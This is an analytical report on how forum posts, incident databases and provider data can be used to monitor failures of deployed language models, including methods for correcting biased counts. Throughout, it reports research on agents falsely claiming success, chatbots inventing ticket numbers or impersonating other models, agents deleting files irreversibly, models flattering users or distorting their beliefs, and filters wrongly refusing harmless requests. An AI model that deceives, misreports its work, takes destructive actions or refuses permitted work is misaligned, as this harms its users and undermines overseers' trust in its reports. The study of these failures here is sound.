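The drug-safety research shows that a method with many encouraging case studies can perform no better than chance when researchers test it on a fixed list that includes false leads. It leaves open whether modern language models could detect problems early.

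### The hindsight problem

Most accounts of forum posts giving early warning start from a known failure. For example, someone hears that a chatbot abused a journalist, searches old threads for similar complaints, and finds one from three months earlier. Such a search almost always succeeds because people complain about chatbots all the time.

Suppose complaints about rude chatbots appear at random, about once every 30 days, and are unrelated to any particular failure. A researcher who searches the 90 days before a famous case will find at least one complaint about 95% of the time (1 − e^(−90/30)), and the earliest one found will precede the case by about 65 days on average. Searching 180 days raises that average to about 150 days. The apparent lead time depends mainly on how far back the researcher searches, and none of the posts gave any warning.

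The Sidney post named the same chatbot and described very similar behaviour, which suggests it was not a coincidence. But it was one complaint among an unknown number of strange stories about chatbots. To judge whether someone should have acted on it, one would need to know how many equally alarming posts from the same months turned out to be false alarms.

Studies that start from official reports and look back for earlier forum posts leave out false alarms. Suppose a monitor raises 200 alarms in a year, six of which precede official reports of the same failures. If there were ten official reports that year, such a study would find that the monitor anticipated 60% of them, even though only 3% of its alarms were followed by a report. An operator needs the second figure to estimate how many alarms must be checked for each failure caught early.

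The choice of failures introduces another bias. Some failures become famous because people posted about them, so a list of famous cases will favour forums. A researcher who starts from official records is more likely to include a breach like the one at Medicare, which has no known post. Lead time also cannot be measured for a failure that no database records, however promptly a developer posted about it.

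Using a language model to filter posts adds a new form of hindsight when an operator tests the filter on old posts. The training data of a model built in 2026 may include news stories about failures in 2025, so the model could flag an obscure early post from that year because of those later stories. Hiding the dates would not help if the post names the product. The operator would need a model whose training data ended before the failures became public, or would have to test the filter on future events.

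### Replaying old posts

A careful test on past data is a reasonable first step, and the drug-safety project WEB-RADR is a good model. It built a reference dataset with a date for each entry and used it to compare VigiBase with social media. An equivalent list for language models would contain failures from incident databases and providers' published accounts, each with the date the report became public.

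The list also needs false leads. These could be alleged failures that investigators later traced to a user's settings, or plausible but unconfirmed failures in a specific product, such as a particular coding agent leaking passwords. If the monitor raises alarms about false leads as often as about real failures, an early alarm is little evidence that a failure is real.

The operator then replays the archive one day at a time, showing the monitor only the posts that existed that day, in the wording they had then. The operator must also use only earlier data to choose communities, fit topics and set alarm limits. Few teams will have saved enough copies to do this properly, and the replay will be incomplete for vanished sites like the Sidney forum.

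### A prospective test

A prospective test avoids most of these problems because the monitor has to commit itself before anyone knows which failures will be reported. It could run for a year as follows:

1. Before the start, the operator publishes the list of forums, the filter's instructions, the alarm rule and the method of scoring. If any of them has to change, the results before and after the change stay separate.
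2. The monitor records each alarm on the day it occurs, with the product, the suspected failure and the posts behind it. To protect sensitive details, the operator can publish only a hash, a short code calculated from the text that would no longer match if someone edited the record.
3. A separate team, which does not see the alarms, collects every formal incident report about a deployed model from chosen databases and providers' websites.
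4. After the year ends, two other people match alarms to reports without seeing the dates of either. A match requires the same product and the same kind of failure, so an alarm about "strange behaviour" in a chatbot matches nothing.
5. The operator checks every alarm without a match and classifies it as confirmed, refuted or unresolved.

A formal report may appear months after an alarm, so every alarm should be followed for the same period, such as 180 days. Otherwise, alarms near the end of the year may look less accurate than earlier ones because there has been less time for reports to appear.

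Suppose the other team finds 40 formal reports, and the monitor raised an alarm before 12 of them, after another eight, and never for the remaining 20. If the 12 early alarms came 18 days ahead on average, a claimed average lead time of 18 days would be true but would leave out the 28 failures that became public without any earlier alarm. The monitor gave early warning in only 30% of cases. With so few reports, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 17% to 47%. Narrowing it to roughly ten percentage points on either side would take about 80 reports, which may mean running the test for longer than a year.

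Some of the 12 successes could still be luck, because a monitor that raises an alarm about every popular coding agent each month will match many reports by chance. The operator can estimate how many matches are due to chance by pairing each report with the alarms about a different, similarly popular product. If four of the 40 reports still appear to have an early alarm, chance could account for about a third of the 12.

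The alarms should be assessed separately. Suppose the monitor raised 150, of which 20 match formal reports. The other 130 can include real failures too, because databases miss many. Counting them all as false would be as misleading as leaving them out. If the operator's checks confirm 30 of them, refute 60 and leave 40 unresolved, then between 50 and 90 of the 150 alarms were justified, or 33% to 60%.

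The test should also compare the forum monitor with a simpler method, as the drug-safety study did with VigiBase. Two cheap options are an automatic search of technology news and a count of how often people mention each product together with words like "deleted" or "leaked". If the news search raises the same alarms as the forum monitor but later, the forums add only the time gained. The case for paying people to read forum posts is much stronger if that lead is usually three weeks than if it is two days.

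Even during a test, the operator has to warn providers about severe harm at once, which can prompt an earlier formal report and shorten the measured lead time. If the provider repairs the fault before anyone formally reports it, the case will be missing from the results. This problem has no complete solution, but the operator should record each alarm before contacting anyone and report the cases that led to a warning separately, with the dates of the warning and the provider's response.

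## Which failures and which people are missing from the forums

Most failures never lead to a public post. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that monitors coding agents and corrects them. In about 42,800 runs sampled from real use over five weeks, it detected misbehaviour in 12,499 (29.2%). By comparison, Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures in the issue trackers of 13 systems. Many of the 12,499 were probably too minor to post about, such as an agent repeating the same step. But serious failures also go unposted, some kinds far more often than others.

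### From a failure to a post

A failure enters a monitor's count only if six things happen:

1. Someone notices it.
2. That person blames the model or the software around it, and not themselves.
3. They think it is worth posting about.
4. Their employer allows them to post.
5. Moderators leave the post up.
6. The monitor collects it.

The posting probability is the product of these six chances, each calculated for the failures that got through the steps before it. The figures below are invented:

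| Step | Silent error | Destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices it | 5% | 95% |
| They blame the model | 50% | 90% |
| They think it is worth posting | 7% | 20% |
| Their employer allows it | 70% | 70% |
| Moderators leave the post up | 95% | 95% |
| The monitor collects it | 90% | 90% |
| Posting probability | 0.1% | 10% |

A destructive action is about 100 times as likely to lead to a post, even though the last three chances are the same in both columns. Most of that difference comes from the first step, where users are 19 times as likely to notice it.

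Unequal posting probabilities change the mix of failures that a forum shows:

forum share of failure type i = p_i × r_i ÷ (sum over all types j of p_j × r_j)

Here p is a type's true share of all failures and r is its posting probability. Suppose that in one month there are 1,000 silent errors, 500 successful misuses and 100 destructive actions:

| Type | Failures | True share | Posting probability | Expected posts | Forum share |
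|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 1,000 | 62.5% | 0.1% | 1 | 9% |
| Successful misuses | 500 | 31% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Destructive actions | 100 | 6% | 10% | 10 | 91% |

Destructive actions account for 6% of the failures but 91% of the posts. Silent errors are the most common failure, yet there is a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that the forum will contain no posts about them that month. The forum would contain the same 11 posts whether there were 500 misuses or 50,000.

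The forum shares depend only on the ratios between the posting probabilities. If all three probabilities halved, the forum would have half as many posts but the same shares. Collecting from more forums therefore doesn't correct the shares unless the new forums attract different kinds of complaint.

### Errors and deception that nobody notices

Whether anyone notices a failure depends heavily on how visible it is. An agent cannot warn its user about a tool fault it misses. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested how well agents detect such faults. Agents noticed a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of those in which the tool silently returned corrupted data. Both figures overstate how well agents detect faults, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked correctly.

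Agents also report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs in which models from eight families handled simulated customer-service requests. In one run, the agent said it had submitted a return request, but no return existed. False claims of success made up 44–52% of failures in the settings where only the agent controlled the system, but 3% in the one setting where a simulated customer could check the result. The paper calls for tests in more settings where the customer can check before concluding that checking caused the difference. A real customer might discover the missing return weeks later and blame the shop.

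Automatic checks miss many such errors too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 code-repair runs by agents, and neither tests nor a language model's review was enough to catch them. The tasks came from two security datasets, so the 17% rate may not apply to everyday programming.

Running the task again may not reveal a failure. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had several models attempt the same programming tasks repeatedly. Most of the failing runs of GPT-5, now an old model, were on tasks where it submitted a plausible but wrong solution every time. The agreement between runs would have reassured a developer who repeated one of these tasks to check the answer.

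People find some silent failures by using the product. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in which 4,286 automatic tests kept passing during most of the incidents. Having a person look at the product from a user's point of view revealed more silent failures than any other method. But that person worked on the system and could get the fault fixed without posting about it.

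Public reports cannot show how many failures go unnoticed, because a failure that nobody notices is never reported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether and when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed at once in 83%, later in 10% and never in 8%. Security researchers reported the cases in the last group, which typically involved silent theft of passwords or keys. The 8% therefore includes only harm that someone other than the user noticed.

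The same selection affects reports of deception, because users can only post about lies they have discovered. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a case in which the chatbot Grok referred a user for months to nonexistent review queues and ticket numbers. In another, an agent pretended for seven hours to be a different company's model. The researchers found no clear cases of models misstating their own reasoning, and suggest that this may be too subtle for users to notice.

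A fall in posts about deception could mean that users are discovering less of it, even as it becomes more common. Suppose models deceive users 1,000 times a month, users discover 20% of the deceptions, and 5% of those discoveries lead to a post, which makes 10 posts a month. If newer models deceive users 1,600 times a month but users discover only 10% of the deceptions, there will be 8 posts at the same posting rate, a 20% fall despite a 60% rise in deception.

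Sometimes users see what the model does and like it. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. For example, it confirmed some users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

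Someone who is pleased with an answer has no reason to complain about it. A few users later regretted sending messages the model had written, but regret about a relationship is unlikely to appear on a developer forum. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, so their rates do not show how many people were hurt.

### Which noticed failures people post about

The best evidence about failures that developers notice comes from records of their work with coding agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and it flagged 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

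Developers had noticed all of these failures, but the cause was often unclear. The language model that classified the episodes could not determine the cause in 27% of all episodes, and in about half of the episodes involving faulty code or false reports of success. In another 15% of all episodes, the developer's instructions had been vague or ambiguous. A developer who realises this may rewrite the request and see nothing to report.

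Most of the failures were also easy to fix. In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. The developer typed a correction and usually had no reason to tell anyone else. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work.

Public reports describe far more permanent damage than the session logs do. The table compares these logs with the GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed as safety failures and with the file-misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

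| | Session logs | GitHub safety issues | File-misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures examined | 16,118 | 547 | 290 |
| Agent did not follow an instruction | 38% | 40% | 19% |
| Agent gave a false account of its work | 23% | 16% | 11%, where known |
| Harm was permanent or hard to reverse | 0.07% | 27% | 40%, where known |

The last row exaggerates the effect of posting, because the three studies looked for different things. Al Hasan and Biswas excluded failures without practical consequences, and Zhong and colleagues looked only for misuse of files. A fairer comparison leaves out the session episodes that only wasted effort or reduced trust. Of the remaining 1,372, which damaged code or systems, 11 (0.8%) were hard to reverse. The share among the GitHub issues is still about 34 times as high.

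The 0.8% share of hard-to-reverse cases may be too low. The language model agreed with experts about the severity of damage in only 64% of test cases, and a session log can end before the developer discovers what the agent has destroyed. But even five times as many such cases would make up only 4% of the damaging episodes, compared with 27% of the GitHub issues. So developers very probably post about permanent damage much more readily than about damage they can undo.

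This bias helps a monitor meant mainly to warn of severe failures, since people are likely to post about those. But it misleads anyone who uses the posts to judge how dangerous a typical failure is.

Instruction violations make up almost the same share of failures in the session logs as in the GitHub issues. This could mean that developers are about as likely to post about them as about other failures, but the two sources have different selection rules, so the match could also be a coincidence.

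### Employers and moderators

Many people who see agents fail at work cannot write about it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect confidentiality to keep professional developers from sharing transcripts. They think the true rate of scheming-related behaviour is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, but say nobody can tell by how much without the AI companies' internal monitoring data.

Session logs do not fill this gap. Tang and colleagues warn that their collection underrepresents private projects and use inside organisations, because it contains only sessions that developers chose to publish. If forums and public logs provide similar evidence about a failure, that may be partly because both leave out the same companies.

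The missing cases may be unusually serious, since companies give agents access to live systems and customer records. In five of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in the session logs, the damage extended to systems outside the project, and a hobbyist has fewer of those to damage.

Anonymity makes people willing to post some of these reports. In a Reddit post that Rowe and colleagues paraphrase, someone describes a junior colleague pasting more than 200 customer records into a chatbot while trying to fix a database query. Posting this on GitHub, where many developers use their real names, would have been riskier. The kind of user account a site allows can therefore affect which failures people report there.

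Moderation is harder to study because it removes the evidence. Rowe and colleagues used a collection that excludes deleted posts, so they could not count the complaints that users or moderators had taken down. On GitHub, maintainers often mark a new issue as a duplicate of an older one, usually because both concern the same fault. Al Hasan and Biswas removed these duplicates before classifying failures, which can leave out separate losses caused by the same fault.

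Researchers' choices add further gaps. For example, Rowe and colleagues left out all comments because their collection had only some of them, so they would not have counted a reply such as "this happened to me too".

### Misuse, harm to other people and blocked requests

Someone who uses a model to commit fraud has no reason to report on a forum that the model helped. Honest developers could still raise the danger there, but they seem to give it little thought. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 37,401 mentions of risks from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. They compared these with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

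| Kind of risk or harm | Developers' mentions | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Safety failures and technical limits | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Developers copy risk sections from one another so often that 96% of the sections were exact duplicates. This copying does not explain the low figure for malicious use, which was 4% both before and after the researchers removed the duplicates.

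The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about forums. Model cards list what might go wrong with a model, while forum posts usually describe failures that have already happened. The incident database also favours newsworthy harms such as deepfake scams over wrong answers in spreadsheets. The study supports the narrower conclusion that developers' own writing is a bad place to look for misuse.

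Victims of misuse do write about it, but mostly outside developer forums. Rowe and colleagues sorted 16,076 Reddit posts under fraud, scams and impersonation, and 14,929 under deepfakes and other synthetic media. The posting probability for misuse is therefore above zero in some places, unlike in the invented example. But a victim of a cloned voice can rarely tell which model produced it, so even a clear report may not help anyone find the guardrail that failed.

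Harm to other people goes unreported for a similar reason. Those affected often do not know that a model was involved. A job applicant may receive a rejection without learning that software wrote it. More than 70% of the posts in the Reddit study describe harm to the author. Harm to others appears when a witness writes about it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) quotes one such post, whose author was surprised to see an agent give out the names and reservation times of real customers, who may never have found out.

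Forums have an advantage over a company's own records of model use because they are open to anyone the product has affected, while the records cover only the people who used it.

Wrongly blocked requests are much easier to report than attacks that get through, because users see the refusal at once, often learn from the message that a policy is responsible, and are annoyed by the delay. Rowe and colleagues counted 24,513 posts about content filters that blocked harmless material, more than eight times the 2,930 about people using AI to create malware and cyberattacks. These counts don't show that filters block harmless requests eight times as often as they let an attack through. A few of the complaints may even come from people who didn't mention that their requests were harmful.

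Complaints about false refusals are not common on every site. They made up only 12 of the 547 GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed. Coding agents may refuse fewer requests than chatbots, or developers may reword the request and continue.

A provider that adjusts its guardrails in response to forum complaints could make them worse without noticing. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 legitimate requests a month and wrongly allows 1,000 harmful ones. If 2% of the wrongly blocked requests lead to a complaint and people misusing the model stay silent, the forum gets 20 complaints a month. If the provider then loosens the filter so that it blocks 500 legitimate requests and allows 2,000 harmful ones, complaints fall to 10 a month, even though the filter's total mistakes rise from 2,000 to 2,500.

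### People who seldom post

Forums overrepresent some groups of language model users. Rowe and colleagues cite surveys showing that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, X's users tend to be technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, which favours reports about coding agents over those about chatbots in health care, education or government. Both descriptions cover all of a site's users, and the people who post about AI failures could be a still narrower group.

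Developers who do not write in English are missing from many collections. Some use programming sites in their own languages, such as the Russian and Chinese sites that researchers have compared with Stack Overflow. Even if a monitor added those sites, its filter might work less well on them, and Rowe and colleagues tested theirs only in English. Comparing forum posts with incident databases would not expose the gap, because databases built from news also overrepresent events reported in English, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns.

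Beginners see failures without recognising them. An experienced programmer may know that an agent should not have changed a configuration file, while a beginner may assume that the change was part of the job. Beginners are also more likely to blame themselves when something breaks. They now ask far fewer questions on Stack Overflow than they did before ChatGPT, so other users have lost many chances to recognise the fault for them.

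People who use a finished app are less likely than developers to post on the forums. They may not know which model the app uses, or that it uses one at all, and they complain to the company that made the app. Their complaint reaches a developer forum only if someone at that company connects it to the model and posts about it.

That route often fails at the first step, collecting feedback from users. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who build software on existing models and surveyed another 86. Survey respondents rated how often they followed eight safety practices on a scale from 1 to 4. Collecting users' feedback about safety had the lowest average, 2.86, and 12.8% of respondents said they never did it.

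The survey did not ask whether developers write publicly about the complaints they receive, so it cannot show how many of those complaints never reach a forum. Reports can be lost at every step, however. If patients tell their clinic about one bad answer in five, the clinic passes on one in five of those complaints to the app's maker, and the maker writes a forum post about one in five of the complaints it receives, only one bad answer in 125 will reach a forum.

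Developers' priorities may make some complaints less likely to reach the forums. Survey respondents rated irresponsible or unintended use of the software, which includes relying too heavily on a model's answers, as the least important of eight safety concerns. Gao and colleagues found the same problem in 270 of 874 entries (30.9%) in the AI Incident Database. Developers do take unintended use seriously, rating it 4.21 out of 5 compared with 4.56 for the top concern, but one who hears that a customer trusted a wrong answer may still see it as the customer's mistake and not a failure of the model.

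### When posting habits change

A bias that stayed constant would distort comparisons between failures but not the trend of any one of them. If developers always posted about 5% of deletions, a doubling of posts would mean a doubling of deletions. Posting probabilities change, however, and the number of posts gives no sign of it:

| | Normal month | After a famous case | After a faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
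| Deletions | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Posting probability | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected posts | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A statistical test cannot distinguish the last two columns, because it can only show that the number of posts has risen. Each failure's share of posts can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example with 11 posts, suppose a news story makes people look for silent errors and raises the probability that a silent error leads to a post from 0.1% to 1%. There will be 10 posts about silent errors instead of one, and the share of posts about destructive actions will fall from 91% to 50%, although the number of destructive actions has not changed.

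A famous case can double the posting probability through modest changes in behaviour. After reading about an agent that deleted a company's database, developers check their own files more carefully, suspect the agent sooner and expect others to be interested. If their chances of noticing a failure, attributing it to the agent and posting about it each rise by 26%, the posting probability doubles (1.26³ ≈ 2). *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) includes Google search interest in its model of incident reports to help separate surges in attention from changes in risk.

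People can also lose interest in a failure as they get used to it. *Babysitting AI Agents* tracked Reddit posts about agents from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that the share about agents not doing as they were told fell from 31% to 21%. But in the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, the share of failures in which an agent broke an explicit rule rose over much of the same period.

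Both trends could be accurate. Users may have stopped posting about disobedient agents because it no longer surprised them. Posts about agents that ran without stopping or sat idle became more common, which could also have lowered the Reddit share. The two studies define disobedience differently and cover different users, so the contrast does not prove that posting habits changed. Even so, it shows that a falling share of posts is weak evidence that a failure has become less common.

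Forum posts and session logs can also show opposite trends. In the session logs, failures per developer message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, while Rowe and colleagues found an increasing number of posts about AI harm on Reddit. Growing use of agents could explain this difference. Part of the decline in the logs may come from developers changing tools. Command-line agents had 0.05 failures per message, compared with 0.13 for agents built into a code editor, and the command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months.

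Some complaints have moved from public forums to private channels. A developer who would once have asked strangers why a script had deleted a folder can now ask an AI assistant, often the same agent that deleted it. In 91% of the visibly resolved failures in the session logs, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The provider has a record of such an exchange, but nothing appears on a forum. Complaints made in company chat groups and private support tickets also stay off the forums. As more people use these channels, public posts about a failure can decline even as the failure becomes more frequent.

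Moderators can suddenly change the number of complaints a monitor records, even when the failure is as common as before. Suppose a forum has 40 posts a month about deleted files, and its moderators begin to merge similar complaints into one long thread. A monitor that counts only new topics may then record five a month, and the drop will look like a successful repair. The other 35 complaints are in the thread, where the monitor can find them if it also collects replies. Counts can rise just as misleadingly when a community opens a section for complaints and invites people to use it.

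Improvements to the agents' software can also increase the number of posts. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. In 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. If coding agents adopted such a system, users would see unwanted deletions that they would previously have missed. Some would post about them, so reports of deletions could increase even as fewer people lost files.

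## Correcting forum counts with other data

Other data can help distinguish a real increase in failures from heavier use or a change in posting habits. However, each kind of data removes only some of the bias, and dividing forum counts by the wrong figure can make a comparison worse.

### Dividing by use

Dividing the number of posts by exposure gives a rate, such as posts per million agent sessions or per million API calls, which makes popular and little-used models easier to compare. However, different measures of use can give opposite results, as in this invented month for two coding agents:

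| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about deleted files | 40 | 30 |
| Sessions | 10 million | 5 million |
| Calls to the model | 100 million | 150 million |
| Posts per million sessions | 4 | 6 |
| Posts per million calls | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Agent A looks worse than Agent B by raw count and per call, but B looks worse per session. B's sessions average 30 calls and A's only 10, so each session with B has more chances to go wrong. The rate per session is useful for deciding whether to let an agent work alone for an afternoon, and the rate per call is useful for comparing how the models handle single steps. Both rates should exclude use in which the failure could not have happened, such as sessions where the agent had no permission to change files.

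Outsiders can rarely get usage figures. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real-world use is concentrated in a handful of AI companies. Published figures are mostly proxies. Ramp, which issues company credit cards, estimates the adoption of AI models from the bills of 70,000 businesses. Its figures for July 2026, which Willison (2026) quotes, put Claude Opus 4.8 at 28.0% of spending on Anthropic's models and the more expensive Fable 5 at 8.0%.

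Dividing post counts by spending can mislead because models differ in price. Suppose a forum had 28 posts that month about deletions by Opus 4.8 and six about deletions by Fable 5. That is 1.0 post per percentage point of spending for Opus and 0.75 for Fable, so Fable looks safer. But if a Fable session costs twice as much, the same money buys half as many sessions, and Fable's rate per session is 1.5 times that of Opus. Spending and posts also need to cover the same period. Opus 5 came out on 24 July and had 3.5% of that month's spending, so dividing August's complaints by July's spending would make it look much worse than it was.

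Even when the number of sessions is known exactly, the number of posts per session still depends on how often users post about a deletion. If 2% of Agent A's deletions and 6% of Agent B's lead to a post, A's four posts per million sessions correspond to 200 deletions and B's six correspond to 100. A is then twice as likely to delete files in a session, although B has more posts per session.

Companies' openness has a similar effect on incident lists. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, warns that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, and that none of its counts estimates how common failures are or how risky a vendor is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. This is only weak evidence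 that OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous, because the count doesn't adjust for how much they are used and, as the study notes, incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

### Delay, exposure and media attention

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applies three corrections from disease surveillance to entries in the AI Incident Database, using self-driving cars and deepfakes as test cases.

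The correction for delay, which epidemiologists call nowcasting, estimates how many reports of recent events are still to come:

estimated final count = reports so far ÷ share that has usually arrived by now

Half of the deepfake incidents since 2021 reached the database within a day, and 97.7% within four months. The researchers adjusted the counts for the last four months, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five. For self-driving car incidents, the average delay was 170 days.

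A forum monitor can correct for late posts if it knows when failures happened as well as when people posted. If 60% of posts about deletions usually appear within a week of the event, 12 posts after one week imply a final total of 20. The correction fails when the delay changes. If a news story prompts people to post sooner, and 18 of the same 20 posts arrive in the first week, the formula predicts 30. The correction also can't account for failures that nobody will post about.

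Self-driving cars are a good test of the exposure correction because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The incident database had 39 incidents for a period in which cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in the state, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile fell, which suggests that increased driving kept the count from falling. But the drop in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the incidents came from several places while the mileage covered only California.

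The researchers also compared the database's monthly counts with the mandatory collision reports and found a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation either. In October 2023, the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the press-based database rose. Anyone watching only the database could have concluded that the suspension had made things worse.

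For deepfakes, the researchers tried to correct for media attention as well:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × search interest + log(exposure)

No one counts how often people use deepfake tools, so the researchers measured exposure by the GitHub stars (public bookmarks) of eight such tools, giving older stars less weight. A rise of one standard deviation in search interest, taken from Google Trends, was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents. This estimate is imprecise (p = 0.121). The 95% confidence interval calculated from its standard error runs from about 0.85 to 4.2, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to a fourfold increase.

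Using search volume to correct forum counts for publicity can also remove part of a real rise in incidents. If a dangerous new failure makes people search for the subject, the correction will subtract some of the extra incidents as if publicity had caused them.

The paper reports that its adjusted figures show a lasting rise in deepfake risk starting in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. The researchers prefer this date because it held across the widest range of settings, but the earlier date is doubtful because their own analysis puts the main jump in January 2023 when they use a finer setting. They conclude that statistical models alone cannot determine how risky a technology is, and recommend that experts who know how people use the technology interpret the figures.

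### Estimating what both lists missed

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* traces it to ecology, where researchers catch and tag some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. For AI failures, a forum and an incident database can serve as the two catches:

estimated total = incidents on the forum × incidents in the database ÷ incidents in both

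Suppose that in one year a forum yields 120 separate incidents, a database lists 40, and 12 are in both. The forum contains 12 of the database's 40, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 400. The two lists contain 148 different incidents, so about 252 are in neither.

With only 12 matches, the estimate is rough. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version by Chapman that reduces the bias in small samples:

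estimated total = (120 + 1) × (40 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 381

The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 225 to 537. The interval accounts only for chance variation, and the bigger danger is that the two lists are not independent.

Publicity makes the estimate too low because it puts the same incidents in both lists. Suppose the 148 incidents include some famous ones:

| | Forum | Database | Both | Estimated total |
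|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely publicised | 20 | 10 | 8 | 25 |
| Little known | 100 | 30 | 4 | 750 |
| All together | 120 | 40 | 12 | 400 |

The separate estimates for famous and obscure incidents add up to 775, almost twice the combined estimate. The forum covered 80% of the famous incidents but only 13% of the obscure ones, and the combined calculation wrongly applies a 30% rate to both. Splitting the lists by publicity corrects this, but the estimate for obscure incidents then depends on four matches. A fifth match would have lowered it to 600.

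Database editors may also find cases by reading the forum. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call such cases "precaptured" and show that referrals between sources can seriously bias the estimate. If six of the 12 shared incidents entered the database only because an editor saw the forum thread, then the editors found 34 incidents independently, six of which were also on the forum, and the estimate rises from 400 to 680.

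The estimate leaves out failures that cannot appear in either list. If nobody notices a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, it reaches neither the forum nor the database, and the estimate is still 400 however many such errors there were.

Failures that can appear in only one of the lists cause a different error. Suppose 20 of the database's 40 incidents are frauds, which the people who commit them never post about. Only the other 20 could have appeared on the forum, and 12 of them did, so the estimate for failures that people might post about is 120 × 20 ÷ 12 = 200. The original estimate of 400 is twice as large, but it does not include a valid estimate of the number of frauds.

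Researchers cannot tell from two lists which of these errors is larger. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that researchers cannot directly test whether sources are independent or whether every case is equally likely to appear. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources, so that the third can help show how the other two are related.

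*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) uses several lists to estimate how many deadly incidents at sea are missing from a UN-run database. It sorts the sources for each of the database's 1,562 incidents into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. The model allows the lists to overlap for reasons other than chance, since journalists may repeat a government press release. It estimates a total of 2,170 to 2,952 incidents, which means the database contains 53–72% of them. Incidents with fewer deaths were more likely to be missing.

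All four lists came from one database, whose staff may not have recorded every source for an incident. Zens and Sigman therefore treat their result only as an estimate of what that database missed. The same limit would apply to "forum", "news" and "provider" lists built from the sources cited in an AI incident database.

Matching is harder for AI failures than for shipwrecks because forum users often leave out the company's name and the date. If the operator overlooks four of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 400 to 600. Databases also divide events differently. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a story that stays in the news can become several entries. The operator should merge these entries before counting.

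### What providers find in their own data

Providers can search for failures in conversations that no user has complained about in public. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and look for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then decide whether ChatGPT's behavior could explain the change, quote the evidence, and group similar cases. They have reviewed millions of conversations in several languages.

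ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one such conversation, ChatGPT kept saying it would finish work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, the user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The judges also found problems that users did not seem to have noticed.

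This method finds new kinds of failure well but misses many individual cases. Sheahan does not report how often moods worsened or rules were broken, but hypothetical figures show why cases are missed. Suppose moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a rule violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The conversations with worsening moods would then contain less than 10% of all violations. Failures that please users, such as flattery, are especially likely to occur in the other conversations.

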